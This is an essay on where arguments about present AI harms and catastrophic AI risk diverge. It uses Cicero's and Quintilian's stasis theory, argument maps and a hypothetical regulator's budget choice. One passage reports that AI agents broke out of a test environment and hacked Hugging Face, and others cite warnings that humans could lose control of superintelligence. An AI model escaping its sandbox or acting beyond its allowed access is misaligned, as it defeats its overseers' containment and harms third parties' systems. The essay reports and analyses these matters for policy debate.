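# Where arguments about present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk actually diverge

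## The two camps and what each one claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm, and more capable systems may do far worse. People who work on AI policy disagree about which problem governments, funders and researchers should deal with first. The present-harms camp wants them to start with what is happening now, such as discrimination by automated decision systems, surveillance and lost work. The catastrophic-risk camp wants them to start with the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, or at least to rank it with the world's highest priorities. Each camp is a position that people hold for various reasons, not an organisation.

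Most people associate the camps with two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety, though the match is loose. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics, on his account, covers biased systems, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. AI safety covers what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to avoid a powerful system whose goals conflict with human ones. Häggström is a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, which may affect how he judges the dispute.

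A *present harm*, which many writers call a *near-term harm*, is damage that AI systems now in use are doing, or will do as they spread, without becoming more capable. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale. An *existential risk* is a catastrophic risk of a particular kind, that of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which argues against doomsday talk, quotes a standard definition of existential risk as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently or drastically curtail its potential". Some writers use the term more loosely. Jacobin's *Is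 There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) counts extreme disruption of the labour market among the existential risks.

Much of the literature sorts the same dangers into "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström wants to drop those words, because many leading experts think the decisive advances may come this decade. The essay *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) objects instead that "near term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and that discrimination will be around for a long time anyway.

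### What each camp argues

The present-harms argument starts from harm that AI has already done to people. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the risks are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future", and that experts had been warning about them for years. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender hold the same position, and in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* they ask for research and policy that will "keep the focus on not using this technology to hurt people".

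People on the ethics side argue that algorithmic harm falls mostly on minorities, and that elites find extinction gripping because it is one of the few AI harms that would reach them too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts short-term forecasting but holds that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, until nobody can sensibly plan around them. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes AI ethics as a field that traces failures to institutions and data that carry old inequalities forward. If that diagnosis is right, regulators and courts can start work today without waiting to settle what a future machine might do.

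Most of this does not depend on catastrophe being impossible. Someone could fully accept the moral and practical points and still think AI might one day kill a great many people.

Häggström summarizes the catastrophic-risk camp's argument. He claims that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the thinking needed to take over the world, and that developers could do so in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure the machine's goals fit human values, it may develop quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. If he is right, building ever more capable AI without first solving this "alignment problem" risks a conflict that humanity could lose. Häggström adds that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for solving it.

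In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that institutions should be in place before the danger arrives, as they were not before COVID-19.

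These claims leave open which problem should come first. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, puts catastrophic risk first. In a remark that Häggström quotes, he calls the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", while adding that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. Others in the camp don't argue that catastrophic risk should come first.

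### From the open letters of 2023 to the autumn of 2026

The disagreement is older than 2023, but two open letters that spring made it public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter covers more than its reputation suggests, raising propaganda and the automation of jobs before nonhuman minds and loss of control.

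The drafters cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, in their footnotes. Three of its authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given. She told the agency that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that some people do not have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the drafters had also cited, objected on different grounds. She had argued that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she pointed out that it need not reach human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term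 and long-term risks seriously.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories, who included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranks AI extinction equally with those risks but does not compare it with present harms such as biased hiring software. The organisers also wrote that it was crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing.

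A critical reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), granted that extinction would be terrible but questioned the urgency when a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. It added that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That summer, an editorial in Nature argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI, which benefits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) responded to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, quoting its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

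The argument came back with more force in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, then resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Fortune (2026) attributes the reach of these warnings partly to the public mood. When Hinton left Google and gave his warning in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash against AI. By 2026 people were angry about data centres, and politicians were listening.

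The present-harms side replied within weeks. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), built his case on an incident from that spring. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to report on the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces had mobilised to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, before officials noticed the mistake. The example doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because an ordinary error in a present-day system could have led to a war between nuclear powers.

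In October the science writer Philip Ball took another approach in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, and says the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he had a thousand other worries about things that were already going to happen, jobs among them.

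### Why two camps are too few

Marcetic, Ball and Mollick all object to the attention that extinction receives, but their beliefs differ. Marcetic and Mollick both say that people should worry about rogue agents and superintelligence. In the same month, by contrast, the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" on X and argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the extinction fantasy distracts from real damage.

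A *sceptic* thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Putting present harms first is a view about what to do rather than a belief about the future, so people can hold it whether or not they are sceptics. Seymour, Bender and Hanna are sceptics who put present harms first. Marcetic and Mollick also put present harms first but are not sceptics. Ball's title suggests scepticism, though his main argument is about who sets the terms of the debate.

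Other sceptics do not argue about present harms in particular. Fortune (2023) reported on AI experts who played down the nightmare scenario and wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs. They seem to belong in this group, although they also wanted strong regulation, which is compatible with several views about which risks should take priority. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, are a clearer case because most of them dismiss talk of extinction and also have little patience with AI ethics. Häggström treats them as a third pole of the debate.

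| | Takes the danger of catastrophe seriously | Thinks a catastrophe very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Puts present harms first | Marcetic in Jacobin; Mollick, speaking to Mills | Seymour in Jacobin; Hanna and Bender |
| Does not put present harms first | Hinton; Hubinger; Christiano in Axios | Accelerationists; probably the experts in Fortune |

The distinction matters because an argument that should persuade a sceptic may not persuade a present-harms advocate. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips responded to the charge of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. He pointed out that the boy who cried wolf lived in a world with wolves, so exaggerated warnings don't show that the danger is unreal. That is a fair reply to Seymour. Marcetic, writing in the same magazine a week later, could make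 his case without denying the danger, because he thought that people focused on it were overlooking harm already being done.

Many people also refuse to choose between the two camps. Brauner and Chan, both safety researchers, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. In an October 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice proposed three US policies to address both current and future harms.

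*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* calls the division into two camps a "false binary". In the caricature, one side cares only about bias and power, thinks the hype is unjustified and blames society, while the other cares only about extinction, believes the hype and looks for technical fixes. The essay lists questions on which people actually divide, including whether uncontrollable AI might cause extinction, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and whether companies gain from talk of existential risk. Answers to these questions correlate, but many people hold combinations that match neither caricature, and both the left and the right are split over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. The essay warns that if people start treating this loose correlation as an identity, each group will have fewer members whom the other will listen to.

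Even so, the essay says the likelihood of out-of-control AI is arguably the main real difference between the groups, and the source of many disputes over urgency, money and regulation. Häggström agrees that this is a core issue. If Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, is right that existential risk is a "ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, and if she is wrong, attempts to silence the safety researchers are a serious mistake. This difference seems to explain the disagreement between Whittaker and Häggström, but it explains much less about Marcetic or Mollick, who could accept the danger and still disagree about what comes first.

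### How the two research fields treat each other in print

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations between authors stay within one field, which suggests that academics are divided. But they also classified 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed", which suggests more overlap. The second figure probably overstates that overlap because the classification relies on keywords, so an author counts as mixed with one paper that matches a safety term and another that matches an ethics term.

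Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers to examine their content. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and 1,780 were AI safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They excluded 19 papers that had no full text online. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each remaining paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. *Integration* is how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores below 3 count as low, so the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

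| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but their scale cannot detect whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on robot navigation that never mentions fairness gets the same rating as one whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. The figure does show that the public quarrel occupies very little of the research literature.

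Open confrontation comes mostly from the ethics side, in 26 papers compared with 6 from the safety side. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others argue that a focus on future threats hides existing damage. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. But the corpus largely leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about AI safety takes place, so dismissive remarks by safety researchers could be common there but missing from these figures.

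The fields engage with each other most directly on values. About three in ten bridging papers and a similar share of confrontational papers deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with roughly one in ten disengaged papers. The bridging papers use safety methods to work on ethical questions, such as whose values a system should follow, while the confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can reduce contested values to a single target. The fields have almost no contact on technical robustness.

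For the 163 papers not classed as disengagement, a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discusses. Of 1,254 coded stances, 70.9% endorse a risk or remedy, 26.3% accept one with conditions, and 1.4% contest one. Some of this apparent agreement must come from the method, since a paper that endorses its own field's favourite remedy adds to the 70.9% just as much as one that endorses the other field's. Only about 17 stances contest a risk or remedy, which is surprisingly few for a set that includes 32 papers classed as radical confrontation. Objections to how the other field frames its subject may have been coded as "accept with conditions".

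The classification has weaknesses too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human scores were no longer independent. Only 100 papers in the sample came from those classified as disengaged, so the check would miss most of any engagement the model had overlooked there. Nobody independently checked the coding of stances. The broad finding of mutual silence could still hold with a fair amount of error, but the percentages for the rare modes are less reliable because they rest on a few dozen papers each.

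Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not expect every disagreement to be resolved, and they think a healthy field should keep some because people legitimately hold different values. They ask for a shared vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from conflicts over values, and technical negotiation from political contest, so that people trying to bring the fields together do not present real differences as consensus.

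## Stasis theory: finding the question on which a dispute turns

Greek and Roman lawyers had terms for different kinds of disagreement. Two opponents usually agree about a good deal, and arguing is unproductive until they find the question at which they stop agreeing. That question is the *stasis*, from a Greek word for standing still. Charney's *Stasis* (2022) contrasts it with *kinesis*, or movement, because at a stasis an opponent refuses to follow the argument any further.

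Historians of rhetoric usually credit the system to Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek teacher of the second century BC whose books are lost. Cicero sets it out in *De Inventione*, though he complains that Hermagoras did not understand what he was promising. Quintilian also describes it in his first-century AD *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), where he excuses Cicero's book as school notes that Cicero worked up when he was very young. Both Romans report the same four questions.

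### Four questions for a courtroom

Every controversy, according to Cicero, contains a question about a fact, a name, a kind or a legal action. In a dispute about fact, the accused says he did not do it. In a dispute about a name, both sides agree on what he did but not on what to call it. Cicero's example is a man who steals a sacred vessel from a private place, where the dispute is whether he committed theft or sacrilege. In a dispute about kind, which later writers call *quality*, both sides accept the deed and its name but argue about how serious it was, or whether it was justified. In a dispute about legal action, the accused challenges the trial itself, objecting that the wrong person is prosecuting him, that the case is in the wrong court, or that it comes under a different law. Cicero says that orators had long made such objections, but that Hermagoras was the first to list them as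 a separate type of question.

Quintilian explains that he found the question in his own cases by going through what each side would say in turn and passing over every point the other side would admit. In his example, the prosecutor says that the defendant killed a man, and the defendant admits it. The defendant then says that the law allows a man to kill an adulterer along with his lover, and nobody disputes the law. But the prosecutor replies that the two were not adulterers, and the defendant insists that they were, so the dispute is over a fact. If the prosecutor grants the adultery, he can still say that the defendant was an exile and had no right to kill anyone, and then the question is one of law. If the defendant had denied the killing at the outset, the dispute would have begun there.

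A trial for killing can depend on a question about adultery or somebody's civil rights. Quintilian calls the deciding question the *basis* of the case, the "most important point on which the whole matter turns", and it may be quite different from the charge. Likewise, people who argue about an AI budget may disagree mainly about a forecast.

### Why public arguments run ahead to action

Modern rhetoricians use the method well beyond the courts. Charney lists five kinds of claim, in order: existence, definition, cause, value and action. She illustrates them with a case against a neighbour over a stolen bicycle. To win, she would have to show that she had a bicycle and the neighbour has it now, that this was a theft and not a loan, that the neighbour had the means and the motive, that the loss mattered, and what the court should do about it. The neighbour does not have to dispute every point.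 She could grant that somebody stole the bicycle and that it is in her garage, and argue only that she was not the thief.

Ancient writers did not treat cause as a separate question. Charney credits Jeanne Fahnestock and Marie Secor with adding it. They proposed it in papers from 1985 and 1988 because causal arguments had become more common and were central to science. Charney also cites a study that found that the use of causal terms in English texts had increased 40% since 1800.

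Public arguments tend to move quickly through this sequence, and Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, tried to explain why. She compared research papers in the journal *Science* with popular accounts of the same findings. In one of the papers, published in 1980, the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported that a talent search had found far more mathematically gifted boys than girls. Their title ended with the words "Fact or Artifact?", and they conceded that their data fitted numerous other hypotheses. *Time* magazine asserted male superiority in its first sentence, asked why in its second, and finished with advice for girls. Within weeks, critics objected in *Science* that the test might measure achievement rather than ability, but the popular press did not report the objections.

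Fahnestock explains that specialists can stay with the question of whether an effect is real, because a research paper is meant to settle that question. General readers want to know why the effect is happening, whether it is good or bad, and what to do about it. She adds that people in the West, especially in the United States, presume that anything bad calls for reform. Charney, borrowing a phrase from Lynda Walsh, calls the result an "upward pull" towards value and action.

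Fahnestock thought this movement inevitable, but her preliminary study of article pairs she picked herself can't establish that. Some public debates get stuck at the question of fact. Charney cites George Pullman's analysis of the Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The witnesses were equally credible, nobody had confirming evidence, and the debate stalled over whether the alleged sexual harassment had happened. Other questions about his fitness for the court dropped out of the debate.

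It is easy to find arguments about AI that go straight to priorities or values. The extinction statement of May 2023 is a single sentence about priorities and does not argue for the forecast behind it. Margaret Mitchell's remark that ignoring active harms is a privilege is about values. A one-sentence statement and a comment to a reporter both leave little room for anything else. But Charney warns that activists who leap to solutions often assume that all right-minded people see the problem as they do. When they are wrong, an onlooker hears two sides demanding different things and cannot tell what they disagree about.

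### Six questions about a danger that lies ahead

Much of the AI dispute concerns events that may never happen, but stasis theory applies to possible future events as well as to the past events that courts judge. One of Cicero's examples of a disputed fact is whether Rome would suffer if it left Carthage unharmed. Quintilian prefers to call this type of question "conjecture" rather than "fact", because people argue about what is likely to be done as well as about what somebody has done.

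For a dispute about the future, it helps to divide conjecture into *forecasts* and *causes*. In a murder trial, both sides reason backwards from a body. The catastrophe in the AI dispute has not happened, so the parties have to argue about forecasts, meaning how capable AI will become and how soon. They also have to argue about causes, meaning how that capability would lead to mass death. Someone can expect AI to outperform every human expert within two years and still see no way for it to cause a catastrophe.

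The question of quality becomes a question of *values*. Cicero's version, the question of kind, already covered whether a thing is just or useful. But a court usually judges a single deed, while a policymaker has to compare different kinds of harm, some nearly certain and others improbable but vast.

Charney's final question, action, becomes *priorities* here, since neither camp proposes to do nothing. Cicero separates a simple question, such as whether to declare war on the Corinthians, from a comparison, such as whether Rome should send an army to Macedonia against Philip or keep it in Italy to face Hannibal. The choice between two threats with one army is closer to AI policy than any of the trials are. A dispute about priorities also includes whether giving money or attention to one danger leaves less for the other.

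Cicero's question about the right court becomes a question of *procedure*, or who decides and who has to prove what. Charney treats procedure as part of action, but people can agree completely on what should come first and still deny that AI companies should make that choice.

The remaining question, *definitions*, keeps its ancient meaning but now comes first. Cicero and Charney both begin with whether the thing exists, which makes sense for a past event because the vessel is missing whatever anyone calls the theft. For a future catastrophe, the parties have only a description, and nobody can score a forecast until they settle what it means. Suppose two people each give a 5% chance to "an AI catastrophe before 2040", but one means at least fifty million deaths and the other means human extinction. An AI-designed virus that killed fifty million people would count as a catastrophe under the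 first definition but not the second.

This change has some ancient support. Quintilian reports that Cornelius Celsus, another Roman writer, put definition under the question of whether a thing exists. Celsus reasoned that a court may have to ask whether there was sacrilege both when the accused denies taking anything from a temple and when he admits taking private money from one. Fahnestock similarly argues that opponents can deny a claim of fact by attacking the definitions of its key terms. Benbow and Stanley's critics did this with "ability". The parties can go on without agreeing on the one correct meaning of "catastrophe", as long as each says which meaning they are using.

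The six questions can be compared with a list in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2011), which starts instead from economics and uses climate policy as its main example. The paper divides factual disagreements into scope (which part of the world to study), model (how it works) and estimate (what the numbers are). It divides disagreements about values into standing (who counts), criteria (what counts) and weights (how much each counts).

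Their "model" is close to causes here, and their "estimate" is close to forecasts. They divide values more finely, separating standing (whether people who are not yet born count at all) from weights (how much they count), a difference that the single word "values" can hide. They have no separate heading for definitions or procedure. They also give a practical reason for sorting disagreements: people who disagree about facts might agree to investigate further, and people who disagree about values can look for a compromise.

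### A regulator with one budget

A national regulator with money for one new programme could audit the algorithms that employers use to screen job applicants and that welfare offices use to approve or stop benefits. It could instead test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. All six questions bear on the choice.

| Question | Ancient counterpart | What the staff might argue about |
|---|---|---|
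| Definitions | Name | Is a wrongly stopped benefit a "safety" failure? How many deaths make a catastrophe? |
| Forecasts | Fact, or conjecture | Within five years, will a model be able to guide a novice through making a deadly virus? |
| Causes | Fact, or conjecture | Would that ability lead to an attack, and would testing the model help to prevent one? |
| Values | Kind, or quality | How does near-certain injustice to thousands compare with a small chance of millions of deaths? |
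| Priorities | Cicero's comparison of two courses | Which programme should come first, and would anyone else do the other? |
| Procedure | Legal action, or the right court | Should the regulator choose, or parliament? Must companies show that their models are safe? |

Ruth and Daniel, two members of the staff, both choose the audits. Ruth expects models to become very capable but sees no plausible route from there to mass death, so she disagrees with the catastrophic-risk camp about causes. Daniel thinks a catastrophe is quite likely, and his reason for choosing the audits is about priorities. He believes that several foreign institutes already test the same models and that one more team would add little, whereas nobody else will audit the welfare offices.

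They could work together happily for years. But if the foreign institutes closed, Daniel would want to move the money to testing, and Ruth would not. Seeing a convincing route to catastrophe might change Ruth's mind, but Daniel would learn nothing he did not already believe. When people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, they have an "incompletely theorized agreement", and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for one on AI policy.

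Karin and Owen, by contrast, choose differently but disagree on only one question. They use the same definitions and accept the same forecasts and causes. They agree that the regulator is the right body to decide and that nobody else will run the programme it rejects. They also accept the same estimates, which are invented for this example. The audits would keep 20,000 people from wrongly losing a job or benefit. The tests would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills fifty million people by one in a million, preventing 50 deaths on average.

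Karin treats those 50 deaths the same as 50 certain ones, so she chooses the tests. Owen thinks that a government owes more to people it is already wronging than to the possible victims of an event that will probably never happen, so he chooses the audits. They might make the same choice if the numbers were much larger or smaller. At these numbers, they have no factual disagreement left to investigate.

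### A test for placing a dispute

A dispute turns on one of the questions if the parties would stop disagreeing once they settled it. If they would still disagree, the analyst can test another.

Cicero similarly analyses the case of Orestes, who in Greek legend killed his mother and defended himself by saying that she had murdered his father. Cicero says that without this reason, Orestes has no defence and no dispute remains.

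Ruth and Karin want different programmes. Suppose Ruth came to accept Karin's view of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If she then chose the tests over the audits, their dispute was about causes. But she might still fund the audits because she shares Owen's view of what a government owes people. She had not needed to mention that view because her doubts about catastrophe were enough to decide the matter. People often stop at the first sufficient reason, so it is worth repeating the thought experiment with two or more questions settled at once. An argument map, which sets out every premise, makes this easier.

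The test also helps classify some of the real disputes. Whittaker and Häggström disagree mainly about how likely extinction is, a question of forecasts or causes. Marcetic and Mollick already take the danger seriously, so their disagreement with Hinton about what should come first must be at least partly about something else, most likely values or priorities.

All this depends on people knowing what they believe and reporting it honestly. Robert and Zeckhauser observe that advocates often present a difference over values as a difference over data or models, because it is hard to persuade people to change their values. Concessions can also be tactical. Charney repeats a rival lawyer's recollection that Abraham Lincoln would concede six points in court and win the case on the seventh. A campaigner who grants "for the sake of argument" that AI could kill everyone may not believe it, in which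 case the concession is a poor guide to what would change their mind.

### Objections to the method

Ancient authors disagreed about how many questions there are. Quintilian records that Celsus counted two, while Cicero counted four in *De Inventione* and three in a later book. Others he lists counted five, six, seven or eight, and he admits that he has changed his own mind. He blames the confusion partly on teachers' "passion for saying something different from their fellow-teachers".

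The disagreement between lists is less damaging than it looks, because whether a thing exists, what it is and of what kind it is recur across them, though authors group these questions differently. Much of the variation comes from whether an author counts objections to the court, questions of quantity and disputes over the wording of laws as separate items. Six is a convenient number for this dispute because each question can divide people who agree on the other five, but since the lists vary, nobody should treat six as a discovery about the nature of argument. Someone studying a different dispute might reasonably merge two of the questions or add another.

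It can also be hard to tell which question a sentence addresses. Charney gives the example of a writer who supports the claim that climate change is real by describing lethal floods. The description concerns existence, but it also alludes to causes and to how much the harm matters. Marcetic's headline in Jacobin, that AI destruction is already here, similarly makes a factual claim, extends the word "destruction" to present harms, and implies that they deserve more attention.

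Charney prefers to sort whole paragraphs by the point each is meant to make. She knows of no study that has divided a text into these questions by its wording alone, and she regards the sorting as interpretation, open to challenge. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same article differently. The placing test partly avoids this problem because it depends on what people would conclude rather than how they phrased it. But it requires people who can be asked, or who have written enough to make their answers clear.

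Lawrence Prelli raises a more serious objection in 2005 work that Charney summarises. He argues that the choice of a frame comes before the ordinary questions. People can treat illegal drug use as a matter of crime, medicine or economics, and those who use different frames may seem to be living in different realities. Prelli therefore adds four "superior" questions (evidential, interpretive, evaluative and methodological) and crosses them with four familiar ones (existence, definition, value and action) to make a grid of sixteen. When he applied the grid to debates over domestic violence, he found that researchers and others involved had framed the subject in seemingly incompatible ways, and that only one researcher had tried to reconcile these framings.

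The regulator's staff could have the same problem. One of them might see the welfare algorithm as a civil-rights matter and refuse to weigh a rights violation against a probability of disaster. Asking this person for a forecast would not address that objection.

One answer is that framing is a kind of definition. Charney herself describes it that way, and *Concepts And Contexts* (2010) uses the four ancient questions to clarify what people mean by framing. Discussing definitions first would then reveal rival frames early. This seems right for a word such as "safety", which can include or exclude a stopped benefit. It seems less adequate where people disagree about what counts as evidence, since they could agree on every definition and still reject each other's proofs.

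Rival frames can sometimes be reconciled. Charney describes a study in which Scott Graham and Carl Herndl used a version of Prelli's system to follow a group of professionals concerned with pain. The members began with quite different ideas of what pain is and how to know about it, and they ended with a productive way of talking that drew on several of those ideas. But they had a common purpose, and people in the AI dispute often do not agree that they have one. Philip Ball, for example, could accept every probability in the catastrophic-risk argument and still object to the AI industry's control over the story. Of the six questions, the one about procedure is closest to his complaint.

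## Argument maps, and what they show about recorded debates

The test for placing a dispute works only if the analyst knows everything that a person's conclusion depends on, and people seldom say it all. An argument map helps fill in what they leave out. It is a diagram or numbered list that shows which premises support which conclusion and where objections apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the idea appears in Richard Whately's 1826 logic textbook and in the "evidence charts" that Wigmore devised in 1913 for complicated chains of legal reasoning.

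### How to draw a map

A University of Rochester guide tells students to restate an argument's conclusion and central premises in clear, literal terms, add the premises that the author left out, and number the lines. Much of the work is rewriting, which includes dropping digressions and turning rhetorical questions into statements. For example, "Can anyone seriously believe a chatbot will kill us?" becomes "A chatbot will not kill us". Each line should make one claim. Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder, in a chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), warn students that a line with a word such as "because" in it probably contains both a premise and a conclusion.

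Unstated premises are harder to map. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a Humane Society official supported a prison sentence for a man who organised dog fights, arguing that minor penalties would not deter him. Her argument depends on two premises she left out: that penalties should deter, and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks criminals should compensate their victims would dispute the first, a claim about values, while a criminologist might dispute the second, a claim about causes.

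Often several premises could fill the same gap. The Rochester guide says to add whatever makes the argument *valid*, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends charity, which usually means adding the weakest premise that completes the argument. Suppose a campaigner says that the regulator should fund the audits because welfare algorithms are hurting people now. "Governments should always deal with present harm first" would complete her argument, but so would "Governments should deal with present harm first when the alternative is very unlikely to happen". A critic who assumes the first premise can refute her easily, but she may never have believed it.

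The mapmaker also marks which premises work together. "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer" assumes that George is not very strong, and neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. Logicians call such premises *linked* and join them with a plus sign. *Convergent* premises each give a separate reason. If an objection to one premise succeeds, the premises linked to it stop supporting the conclusion, but any separate reason still supports it. Davies and his co-authors add that a bad reason doesn't weaken a good one, so counting an opponent's mistakes is a poor way to judge a debate. It isn't always clear which kind of support a speaker intended, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) argues that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter.

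Practice in argument mapping seems to improve reasoning. The chapter in Blair's book cites a meta-analysis by van Gelder in which intensive mapping courses raised students' critical-thinking scores by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the usual effect of a critical-thinking course. But higher test scores don't show that mapping helps opponents understand each other.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a finer division in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains it with Toulmin's example. The *claim* is that Harry is a British subject, and the *datum* is that he was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the rule that connects them, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin also included a qualifier ("presumably"), exceptions (Harry may have become an American) and *backing*,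 the support for the warrant itself. Here the backing is a set of statutes, but a warrant about the religion of Saudi Arabians would need statistics. Two people can therefore accept the same data and reach different conclusions because they use different warrants, and what might settle their dispute depends on the kind of warrant.

### The regulator's choice as a map

In the regulator example, Karin wants the tests and Owen wants the audits, although they accept the same estimates. The map below sets out both arguments, with unstated premises in square brackets.

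| | Premise | Karin | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator is the right body to choose. | needs | needs |
| 2 | It can pay for only one programme. | needs | needs |
| 3 | No other body will run the audits. | accepts | needs |
| 4 | No other body will run the tests. | needs | accepts |
| 5 | The audits would keep 20,000 people from wrongly losing a job or benefit. | needs | needs |
| 6 | The tests would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills fifty million people by one in a million. | needs | accepts |
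| 7 | Preventing 50 deaths on average matters as much as preventing 50 certain deaths. | needs | rejects |
| 8 | [Preventing 50 certain deaths matters more than preventing 20,000 wrongful losses of a job or benefit.] | needs | has not said |
| 9 | A government owes more to people it is already wronging than to the possible victims of an event that will probably never happen. | rejects | needs |
| 10 | [A government that allows unfair hiring software is wronging the applicants.] | has not said | needs |

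Karin concludes from premises 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + [8] that the tests should be funded. Owen concludes from 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9 + [10] that the audits should be funded. Both accept premises 1 to 6, though only one of them needs some of these, and they diverge at 7 and 9, which are warrants in Toulmin's sense.

The premises in brackets are new. A colleague could agree with Karin that possible deaths count in full and still choose the audits, because he rejects premise 8 and thinks 20,000 ruined livelihoods outweigh 50 deaths. Owen's argument also has a gap. A welfare office belongs to the government, but most employers do not, so his principle about people whom the government is wronging covers rejected job applicants only if he also accepts premise 10. If he doesn't, he has to decide whether the welfare cases are enough on their own.

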